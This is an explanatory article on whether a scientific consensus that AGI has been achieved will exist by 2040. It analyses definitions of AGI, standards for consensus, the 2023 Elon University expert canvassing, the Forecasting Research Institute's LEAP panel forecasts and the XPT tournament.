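# Will There Be a Scientific Consensus by 2040 That Artificial General Intelligence Has Been Achieved?

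## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". That wording is from METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The briefing also notes that definitions vary. Narrow AI, by contrast, can do only specific tasks, like a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. Researchers disagree about where the threshold for AGI lies, which makes it harder to forecast whether they will agree that it has been achieved.

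Several AI companies intend to build AGI. Whether scientists will agree by 2040 that someone has built it is a separate question. Experts answered a question with almost the same wording in a 2023 survey, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*.

At the end of 2026 the strongest AI models solve research-level mathematics problems, write software and operate computers for hours at a time, though their scores vary widely from test to test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks.

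### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, argued that self-replicating factories and machine intelligence could each set off an unstable arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain, able to learn and reason with general knowledge, and usable wherever an industrial or military job would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system could run a mine, pilot an aircraft or plan a battle, and it did not have to be conscious.

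AI researchers got the term independently of Gubrud. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broad, human-level AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2005, and Goertzel was told of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

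Goertzel was never entirely happy with the new phrase, because no real system is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected more than seventy definitions of it. Both objections still apply. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a 2026 Scientific American article, Musser describes how the term changed meaning as it spread from a small, unfashionable group of researchers to Silicon Valley. Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. Many people now say "AGI" when they mean something superhuman, or something conscious, though Gubrud had set consciousness aside.

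### Arrival, recognition and announcement

People often confuse whether anyone will build AGI with whether scientists will agree that someone has built it, or whether companies or the public will say so.

AGI has been built, or has *arrived*, once a system meets a stated definition of it, whether or not anyone agrees that it does. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another, so there is no arrival date until someone picks a definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came when machines began to have language, which would put its arrival some years in the past.

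Agreement that AGI has been achieved always means that a particular group recognises it. Machine-learning researchers, for example, might recognise AGI in a year when philosophers do not.

A company can announce AGI whenever it chooses. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said in effect that AGI was here, and the AGI Society noted that neither named a definition or a test. Companies also have a financial interest in what gets called AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists, among its definitions, a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Meeting that threshold would give a cognitive scientist no reason to believe anything about intelligence, though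 the clause may be sensible in a contract. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that many definitions come from companies and are entangled with the features of their own products, which makes a consistent view less likely.

Public opinion would be weak evidence of whether a scientific consensus exists. The public might accept a confident announcement that most scientists reject, or hold out for a conscious machine long after scientists have stopped caring about consciousness.

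### What would count as a consensus

On the loosest reading, a consensus is a majority of some polled group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a forecasting question that depends on whether more than 50% of the institute's own standing panel will agree that AGI exists. A major advantage of this reading is that anyone can check the result, but most scientists would call a split of 51 to 49 a controversy rather than a consensus.

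In ordinary use, "scientific consensus" means broad agreement among the relevant experts, well above a bare majority, with little live dispute. A supermajority rule puts a number on that agreement. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, sets it at 95%. In *What is future-proof science?*, he counts a claim as future-proof when at least that share of a large, international and diverse scientific community would describe it as a "scientific fact", and he holds that science has never overturned a claim that met this standard. Vickers is looking for knowledge that will last forever, and a consensus could surely fall short of that. His standard would be very hard to meet for AGI. If one expert in fifteen thinks that nothing without a body, or without consciousness, can be AGI, the claim that AGI has been achieved won't reach 95%, however well a system scores on tests.

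Another possibility is that an authoritative body declares that AGI has been achieved. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates the beginnings and ends of recessions, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) describes it as the generally recognised arbiter. AGI has no such arbiter. Aguilera Briones treats who may adopt, certify and revise a definition as an open question, and notes that the process is currently informal. A joint statement from several national academies would presumably carry weight, but a committee can agree on wording that its members' colleagues do not accept.

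Finally, consensus could be judged by what scientists publish rather than what they say when asked. On this reading, a consensus exists once the dispute has died out in the literature. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* warns that disagreement is hard to define and measure, and describes one attempt by Shwed and Bearman. They mapped which papers cite which, measured how sharply the map divides into camps that mostly cite their own side, and argued that these divisions shrink as a field comes to agree. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, observe that the exact claim of interest may appear nowhere in the literature, and that papers written over several years do not show what scientists think now. A worse problem for AGI is that researchers might stop arguing about it because they no longer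 find the term useful, and in the literature this would look a lot like agreement.

These readings can easily give different answers for the same state of opinion. Suppose that in 2040 about 70% of a good panel say AGI exists, but the academies have taken no position and the journals are still full of objections. There would be a consensus only under the majority rule. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore put the chance of consensus at 60% and 10%.

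### Whose agreement counts

No single field is obviously entitled to decide whether AGI has been achieved. Machine-learning researchers build the systems and know how they fail. Cognitive scientists study what general intelligence consists of in people. They know that some patients who lose language after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, which is relevant to how much fluent text reveals about any wider ability. Philosophers have studied for decades what "intelligence" means and whether it requires understanding. Economists are best placed to judge whether a system can take over paid work, which is the test in several definitions.

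The mix of fields on a panel can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of machine-learning researchers say AGI exists, and 30% of experts in each of the other three fields do. A panel in which three-quarters of the members are machine-learning researchers would be 67.5% in favour. A panel drawn equally from the four fields would be 42.5% in favour, so the same opinions would no longer produce a majority.

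Vickers and colleagues faced the same choice when they surveyed scientists about COVID-19. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how far they agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes the disease. About a third (6,807) answered. The sample covered physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences, so most respondents were not virologists. The researchers defend this breadth, arguing that people have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude important voices and that a small pool of specialists invites self-selection and echo chambers. They allow that a narrower pool may suit some questions, depending on how many kinds of expertise a question involves.

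AGI involves about as many disciplines as any question could, which argues for a broad pool, though a different one from the survey's. Its five fields do not include computer science, and it also left out psychology departments. It excluded every scientist working in industry too, partly because their email addresses are rarely public. These gaps matter little for a question about a virus. For AGI, they would exclude most of the people with something relevant to say, including nearly everyone who builds the leading systems. Some sceptics might welcome the exclusion of industry scientists, given the financial interests involved, but it would still be odd to announce a scientific consensus about a machine without asking the people who understand it best.

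### Putting the parts together

A forecast of consensus breaks into a forecast of arrival and a forecast of what scientists would say in each case:

P(consensus by 2040) = P(arrival) × P(consensus given arrival) + P(no arrival) × P(consensus given no arrival)

Here "arrival" means arrival by 2040 under one stated definition. To see how it works, take invented numbers: a 70% chance of arrival, a 40% chance of consensus if AGI arrives, and a 2% chance of consensus if it does not. Then

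0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.28 + 0.006 = 0.286

or a bit under 29%. Nearly all of that comes from the first term. Even if arrival were certain, the total would rise only to 40%, because scientists would still have to agree.

Changing the definition of arrival should change the formula's inputs but not the total, because what scientists say in 2040 doesn't depend on which definition a forecaster uses. With a looser definition, arrival might be 95% likely, but more experts would think the bar too low, so the chance of consensus given arrival might drop to 30%. If the chance of consensus without arrival is 2%, the total is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.02, which is again 0.286. With a stricter definition, arrival might be only 40% likely and consensus given arrival 64% likely. If the chance of consensus without arrival is now 5%, the total is still 0.286. A forecaster can go wrong by combining the high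 chance of arrival from the loose definition with the high chance of agreement from the strict one. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but multiplying 0.95 by 0.64 gives about 61%, more than double the right answer.

A consensus by 2040 requires AGI to arrive early enough for scientists to recognize it by then. The time between arrival and recognition is the *recognition lag*. If the lag is five years, AGI must arrive by about 2035. The 40% in the example is therefore an average over possible arrival dates. The probability should be much higher for a system that arrives in 2028 than for one that arrives in late 2039.

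Recognition can lag behind an event even when the event has a working definition, regular statistics and an accepted referee, as American recessions do. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee works in retrospect and waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions later. One recession began in December 2007, and a Congressional Research Service report dated 15 December 2008 describes the committee's announcement as recent, which puts the delay at about a year. AGI has none of the three, so a longer lag seems the natural guess. However, if AI systems went far beyond the disputed threshold soon after crossing it, arguments about exactly where it lies might soon stop mattering. Brockman seems to expect hindsight to settle the question. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports him saying that people looking back in a couple of years may date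 the creation of AGI to about the time he was speaking.

A consensus could also be wrong. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, recalls that astronomers once believed the Sun circled the Earth, that scientists in the 19th century inferred mental strengths from the shape of the skull, and that many in the 20th fiercely opposed the idea that continents drift. The last term of the formula covers the chance that scientists agree AGI exists when, by the chosen definition, it does not. If that definition is strict, some of those cases would hardly be mistakes, since the scientists might be using a less demanding one. Scientists could also make the opposite error and keep denying that AGI exists after it has arrived, as many did with continental drift. A forecaster has to count that outcome as "no consensus".

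## The 2023 survey that put the question to experts

In the autumn of 2023, Elon University asked a large group of technology experts how likely it was that there would be "a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved". *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports that 19% of respondents thought it very likely, 26% somewhat likely, 24% somewhat unlikely and 25% very unlikely. The other 6% said they didn't know.

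Among respondents, 45% leaned towards a consensus and 49% leaned against. These figures don't show that the probability of a consensus is 45%, or that experts on the whole doubted there would be one.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran the survey from 4 October to 6 November, as part of a longer questionnaire about life with AI in 2040. Twenty-five of the questions concerned AI's effects on areas such as privacy, jobs and elections. Only three concerned AGI: the question on consensus, one on how respondents felt about progress towards AGI, and one on whether AGI could ever threaten humanity's existence, which 48% thought at least somewhat likely. The text of the university's news release for the study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), omits the AGI results.

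### Who answered

The Imagining the Digital Future Center sent the questionnaire directly to about 2,000 experts and encouraged them to share the link. In all, 328 people answered at least one question, and by the Center's count, 231 answered the AGI questions. That means at most about 12% of the invited experts answered the AGI questions. Rainie and Anderson call the exercise a "nonscientific canvassing" because the sample was not random. The Center also commissioned an Ipsos poll of a random sample of 1,021 American adults that October, but it had no question about AGI.

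The Center's mailing list includes many people whom a 2003 study identified as having made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, though the published methods describe no check on whether those predictions came true. The Center added more than 1,000 names to the list in the autumn of 2023.

Among respondents who stated their main area of interest, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists, 14% futurists or consultants, 9% technology developers or administrators and 8% advocates or activists. These shares are for the whole canvassing, with no separate breakdown for the 231. The professors came from law, communications, business and political science as well as computer science. Those who signed their answers to the essay question include Raymond Perrault, co-director of Stanford University's AI Index Report; Vint Cerf, a vice president at Google; a civil engineer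 in Nepal; and a user-experience designer at a bank. Of the 216 who said where they lived, 62% were in North America.

Most of these people would not be among the scientists whose agreement makes a scientific consensus. This matters less because they were asked to predict what scientists will say, not to judge whether a machine is intelligent. A sociologist who has watched other technologies arrive might predict that as well as a machine-learning researcher, but there is no particular reason to think this group is good at it.

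### What respondents took AGI to mean

The published question doesn't define AGI, but the Imagining the Digital Future Center describes it in two ways elsewhere. The Center's results page describes AI that can use what it knows in many different fields and kinds of task, and that should be able to mimic human abilities to learn, reason and understand abstract ideas. A brochure from the Center describes computing so powerful that it could perform any intellectual task a human can, which is a much more demanding standard. A system that did well at most intellectual work but failed at a few things people find easy could meet the first description but not the second.

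The little evidence on whether respondents saw either description is mixed. The published wording of one question in the Ipsos poll includes a definition of AI, so the Center would presumably have printed a definition of AGI too if the AGI question had come with one. But Calton Pu, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, attacked "the definition of AGI" in an essay for the same canvassing, saying it treats humanity as if everyone behaved consistently. That sounds like a reply to a particular text, though he may just have meant the usual definitions.

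In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *It may take an existential threat to knock us off the pedestal*, another respondent, the consultant Stephen Abram, objected to labelling AGI as "so-called near-human-level intelligence". That phrase appears in neither of the Center's descriptions. Respondents most likely supplied their own, differing meanings of AGI.

### Why 49% against 45% is a tie

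Even a perfectly random sample of 231 people would be too small to separate these two numbers. The usual 95% margin of error for a share near one half is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 231) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 points either way. The share leaning towards a consensus could then be anywhere from about 39% to 51% in the wider group. The margin on the gap between the two camps is roughly twice as large, about 12 points, because a person who changes sides takes one away from one camp and adds one to the other. The actual gap was 4 points. In heads, that is roughly 104 people against 113, so five people changing their minds would have reversed the result. The Center's brochure reasonably calls it an "evenly split verdict".

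The margin of error accounts only for chance in random sampling, which this survey did not use. The more serious concern is that people who expect AGI may have been more, or less, likely to complete a long questionnaire about AI. Even a modest difference in response rates would matter. If only 700 of the 2,000 invited experts (35%) leaned towards a consensus, and 15% of them replied compared with 10% of everyone else, the Center would have received 105 answers from the first group and 130 from the rest, and reported that 45% leaned towards a consensus. Nobody knows whether response rates differed in this way, or in which direction.

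### From words to probabilities

The finding that 45% of respondents said "likely" would mean a 45% chance of a consensus only in the unusual case where those respondents were all certain of one and everyone else was certain there would be none. If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, nobody would have said "likely", and the reported figure would have been 0%.

Calculating an average probability from the survey requires assigning a number to each answer. The respondents gave no numbers, so any assignment is an assumption. Here are two possible assignments.

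| Answer | Share of respondents | Symmetric values | Sceptical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 85% | 80% |
| Somewhat likely | 26% | 65% | 55% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 24% | 35% | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 25% | 15% | 3% |
| **Average, without "don't know"** | | **48%** | **37%** |

The symmetric values treat "very likely" and "very unlikely" as equally far from even odds, and do the same for the two "somewhat" answers. The sceptical values assume that people say "very unlikely" when they mean a few per cent, and "somewhat likely" when they mean barely better than a coin toss. Each average is the sum of share times value, divided by the 94% who gave an opinion. With the symmetric values that is

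(19 × 85 + 26 × 65 + 24 × 35 + 25 × 15) / 94 ≈ 48

Counting the "don't know" answers as 50% changes either average by less than a point.

The 48% looks like a finding, but it comes mostly from the assumption of symmetry. Let *a* be the distance of the "very" answers from 50%, and *b* the distance of the "somewhat" answers. The average is then

50 + [(19 − 25) × *a* + (26 − 24) × *b*] / 94

Since *a* can't exceed 50 and *b* shouldn't exceed *a*, the result always falls between about 47% and 50%. The two camps were nearly equal in size, so only a lopsided conversion can move the average far from the middle. The sceptical values lower it to 37%, and their mirror image, with 97% for "very likely" and 20% for "very unlikely", raises it to 59%. The same answers therefore fit an average anywhere from the high thirties to the high fifties, even before accounting for how the Center recruited its sample.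 Two forecasting projects, the XPT tournament and the LEAP panel, avoid the need for conversion by asking for numbers.

The respondents were also further apart than an average would show. About 44% chose one of the two "very" answers, with strong opinions on both sides, so an average of 48% would describe hardly anyone in that group.

### What the question left open

The question did not specify which scientists had to agree, how many, or on what definition of AGI. Respondents who expected the same future could therefore have given different answers, which may explain some of the disagreement in the results. There is no way to tell how much, because the Center collected no written reasons for the AGI answers.

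The Center adds another ambiguity on its results page, where it introduces the AGI questions by asking whether developers can build, test and put AGI into wide use globally by 2040. That is a different question from whether scientists will agree that AGI has been achieved. They could agree that a very expensive laboratory system was AGI even if hardly anyone used it, or still disagree about whether a system in use everywhere was AGI.

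Some respondents discussed AGI in their answers to the general essay question, which asked how AI would have changed life by 2040. These essays can't be matched to answers on the consensus question, but they show how people could reach the same answer for different reasons. Clifford Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, assumed that general-purpose AI would not progress much in the next 15 years, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Posts Tagged 2040*. Anyone who assumed that would expect no consensus that AGI had been achieved, because it would not exist yet.

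Pu had a different reason for doubt. Pu thought AI tools already surpassed many people at the tasks the tools were trained for, but that people learn from their tools and continue to use them. If AGI were defined as surpassing all of humanity, people would therefore have to stop learning before it could be achieved. On that view, AI could improve enormously and scientists might still not agree on when to announce AGI.

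At the other end, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Posts Tagged AGI* lists an essay by Seth Herd, a researcher in computational cognitive neuroscience, who expected AGI in 3 to 15 years, or between late 2026 and late 2038 counting from November 2023. Even this fairly confident forecast leaves open whether there will be a consensus by 2040, because if AGI arrived in late 2038, scientists would have only about two years to agree that it had.

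### How much has changed since 2023

The respondents were judging AI less than a year after ChatGPT's release. While preparing an answer to the survey, Chris Labash, who teaches communication at Carnegie Mellon University, asked ChatGPT for a 1,200-word essay on the future of AI. Labash got "hard-to-argue-with generalities" that read like the work of an eighth-grader who had compiled the first page of Google results. Three years later, the strongest models solve research-level mathematics problems.

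The Imagining the Digital Future Center does not appear to have asked the question again. For its *Being Human in 2035*, 301 experts answered questions between December 2024 and February 2025 about how AI would change human traits such as empathy and curiosity, but none of the questions concerned AGI. The next canvassing, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, drew 386 experts. *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* lists its published questions, which cover AI's influence on daily life, how satisfied people will be with it and how well they will adapt. Some 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years, but no published question mentions a consensus on AGI. The question numbers skip from 3 to 6 and from 6 to 13, so the Center may have asked about AGI and left the answers out. The summaries of later studies in a list of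 the Center's reports don't mention a repeat either.

If the same people answered today, the share saying "likely" would probably be higher, though it's hard to say by how much. Anyone who assumed, as Lynch did, that progress would be slow was wrong and should now think a consensus more likely. Anyone who answered "unlikely" for Pu's reason has much less reason to change their answer, since better models do not settle what AGI means. The survey did not record how many respondents held each view.

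## Forecasts settled by what experts say

No one can score the 2023 respondents' forecasts, because the question didn't specify whose agreement would count or how many scientists would have to agree. Some forecasters avoid this problem with *intersubjective resolution*, in which they name a group in advance and settle the question by what its members later say.

The published forecast closest to the consensus question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has polled since the summer of 2025. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panelists whether and when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Their answers imply about a 20% chance that this will happen by 2039.

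### Why let opinion settle a forecast

Anyone can check whether a forecast about an election or the price of oil came true, but no instrument can detect AGI, and most people who make a forecast for 2100 will die before then. Researchers who want to reward careful forecasts therefore can't score them against the facts, and usually compare them with other people's answers instead.

The simplest version pays people whenever their answers match, which rewards them for guessing the common opinion and keeping their expertise to themselves. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of two people who earn money for putting the same label on a photograph. If one of them recognises an Iberian lynx, that person should just write "lynx", because the other probably doesn't know the exact species.

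In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a better version called reciprocal scoring. The organisers divide forecasters into groups at random, take each group's median answer, and pay the members according to how close their median is to another group's. A group's median is usually more accurate than one person's guess, so forecasters can often match it best by trying to predict the true answer.

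Karger's team tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who each did ten forecasting tasks. Some had no incentive to be accurate, some earned money for matching the outcomes, and some earned money for matching the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. The people paid to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. But they had good reason to think the superforecasters knew more than they did, and it's hard to say who would play that role for AGI. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for use in science, policy or business.

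A panel of experts could vote that AGI exists and be wrong, which is the usual worry about settling forecasts this way. This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive. It matters much less here, because a forecast of consensus is a forecast of expert opinion, and the panel's vote is a small sample of that opinion.

### The panel and its question

LEAP's members are closer to the relevant scientists than Elon University's respondents were, but they are still an unusual group to represent scientific opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Over a third were therefore from think tanks, and there was no category for philosophers or cognitive scientists. The mix may matter less than it seems,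 since the four groups gave similar forecasts on at least one big question, about AI and mathematics.

A standing panel has an advantage over a single survey because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, asking the same people again may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that over half of the panel would come to agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. It then asked for the year in which this would happen, if it happens at all. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

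- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this very demanding. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but managed only 85% of an air traffic controller's tasks would fail, if that job counts as mainly non-physical. A model that a company kept for its own use would also fail, however capable it was. The cost limit is less strict. If a professional costs $100 an hour, the AI could cost $500 for the same work. Calton Pu's objection that people keep learning from their tools doesn't apply here, because human performance is fixed at its 2025 level.

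The institute's summary of the wave also includes a looser definition of AGI, in a footnote to the phrase "AGI timelines": the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the very top, but drops the requirement to succeed in every occupation and sets no cost limit. Panelists presumably answered the detailed version, which reads like resolution criteria, but the two definitions could easily give different dates.

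The median expert put the chance of a majority before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

### The implied chance by 2040

The dates apply only if a majority agrees at some point before 2100, so they have to be multiplied by the chance that it does:

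0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

That gives 20% by 2039. A straight line between 25% in 2039 and 50% in 2050 adds about two points for 2040, which raises the result to roughly 22%. The same correction applies to 2050, the year people are most likely to quote from this survey. An expert with the median answers gives 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, by 2050 and wouldn't reach even odds until the late 2050s.

Strictly speaking, medians can't be multiplied like this. Take three invented experts:

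| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if it happens | Chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 3% |

The shortcut works here because B is in the middle of every column. If B and C swapped their answers in the second column, the medians would still be 80% and 25%, but the final chances would be 57%, 8% and 7.5%, so their median would be 8% rather than 20%. In practice, the people who think AGI most likely probably also expect it soonest, as in the table, so 20% is unlikely to be badly wrong as a median. The average could still be higher, and in the table it is about 27% because A is so confident.

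A bigger problem is that a bare majority of this panel would not be a scientific consensus. If the panel reached 51% in 2038, the dissenters would be unlikely to shrink to a small minority within two years, so 20% is too high an estimate of the chance of a consensus by 2040.

The strict definition has the opposite effect, because scientists might well agree that a system was AGI long before it could outdo the best professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. LEAP also gives its panelists a definition, so they have to agree only on whether a system meets it, while scientists at large would first have to agree that the definition was right. That again makes a majority on the panel easier to reach than a consensus outside it. I don't expect these errors to cancel out exactly, and nothing in the survey shows which is largest.

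The forecasts are also seven months old, which is a long time in this field. In the 2025 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, found with the company's AI.

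One surprise doesn't prove the panel is too cautious, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the panelists' own revisions also suggest that it is. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, those who answered both times raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the institute repeated the AGI question now, the panel would probably give earlier dates.

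In the mathematics forecasts, too, many of the experts who gave low numbers doubted the early dates partly because they expected official recognition to be slow, whatever AI achieved. They pointed to the rules of the prize, which require at least two years between publication and award. For the only prize awarded so far, the gap was more than seven years.

### Did the panelists answer the question?

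In the first wave of its survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. In November 2025, the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but critics soon pointed out that the experts had not been asked for that probability.

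Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, used an election forecast to show how a share of votes differs from a probability. A model that predicts a candidate will win 55% of the vote may put the chance of victory at 70% or 90%, but certainly not at 55%. Similarly, a panelist who predicts that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction.

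The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the numbers. Imagine an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

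so this expert should say 36% about the panel while believing 23% about the world.

When experts predict a share of votes, their best answer also depends on how the institute scores errors. Suppose the 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case. The expert's best answer is the probability-weighted average, again about 36%, if the institute penalises the square of the error, but the more likely share, 20%, if it penalises the size of the error. LEAP uses the square, but few people would work out which answer that favours in the middle of a long survey. David Mathers, a forecaster who took part, admitted misreading the question.

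Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended asking what the panel will say. He said the institute wants to measure how accurate its experts are, and a direct question about how fast AI progressed might have no agreed answer in 2030. Karger added that a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. titotal agreed that the institute needs questions it can score, but replied that a single number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. Someone who answers 50% might be unsure how AI will progress but expect the panel to judge it fairly, or might think that the panelists will choose at random.

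The critics were right about the reporting, and the institute corrected it by early December 2025. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

In Wave 8, the institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, which avoids confusing shares with probabilities. But people can still confuse what the panel will say with what will be true. In its heading for the result, the institute wrote that experts expect AGI to "occur by 2050", without mentioning a vote. Some panelists probably made the same simplification and forecast the year when AGI would arrive. If most of them did, the 20% is a forecast of arrival, and the chance of a majority by 2039 is lower because of the recognition lag.

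The dispute also makes it doubtful that a careful definition of AGI would be enough to produce agreement, because people reading the same detailed text judged it differently. In the "slow" description, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. Bouchard thought this was AGI or nearly AGI. According to one of the report's authors, some people thought AI had already reached that level in 2025.

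### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the median answers, along with those from a follow-up survey about AGI itself.

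| Group | Bostrom affirms by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AGI exists by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 13% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 25% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 20% |

The midpoint between the 2030 and 2050 figures would put the 2040 forecast at about 11% for the superforecasters and about 24% for the experts. The samples were small, with 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answering the Bostrom question. Only five of the experts specialised in AI.

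One philosopher's opinion is easy to check but a poor substitute for a scientific consensus. Bostrom could affirm that AGI has been achieved years before most scientists do, or still doubt it after they agree. The figures for 2100 also presumably depend on someone else answering, since Bostrom was born in 1973.

The last column of the table seems contradictory at first because superforecasters thought Bostrom was more likely to affirm AGI by 2050 than AGI was to exist by 2070. If the chance of his affirmation rises in a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100, it reaches about 42% by 2070, more than three times the 13% they gave for AGI itself.

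Different definitions could explain this. In the follow-up survey, AGI meant that cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, or that AI had transformed the world to a comparable extent. Human labour includes plumbing and nursing, so a system that could do any office job but had no capable robot body might not qualify. Bostrom might still call it AGI. Suppose Bostrom would be 95% likely to affirm AGI if AI could replace all human labour. The two superforecaster figures then fit together if

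0.42 = 0.13 × 0.95 + 0.87 × *x*

which makes *x* about 34%. In other words, the superforecasters would have to see a one-in-three chance of Bostrom affirming AGI in a world where cheap AI had not replaced human labour. That's not an absurd thing to believe. For all experts, the same calculation gives about 50%, which is harder to accept but still possible.

Definitions can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same groups contradicted themselves where the definition stayed the same. Both thought the world economy was more likely to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 than before 2100, although any such year before 2070 would also be before 2100. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance for 2070 and 3% for 2100, while experts gave 16% and 10%.

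The follow-up survey also differed in offering no reward for accuracy and no discussion with other forecasters, which could have lowered the quality of the answers. Most of the 78 superforecasters who answered it had not answered the Bostrom question. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from careless answers and a different set of people. How much is unknown, but the definitions could account for most of the gap.

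Discussion during the tournament did not reliably reduce disagreement. On the Bostrom question, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42%, while the spread among the AI experts roughly tripled. There were only five experts, so one person changing their mind could have caused that increase, and the result is only weak evidence that more debate might not lead to consensus.

The XPT also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who did it worst. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People with alarming views about the future were, on average, worse at judging what others believed. Similarly, on LEAP's question, a panelist who feels sure that AGI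 is near may overestimate how many colleagues will agree.

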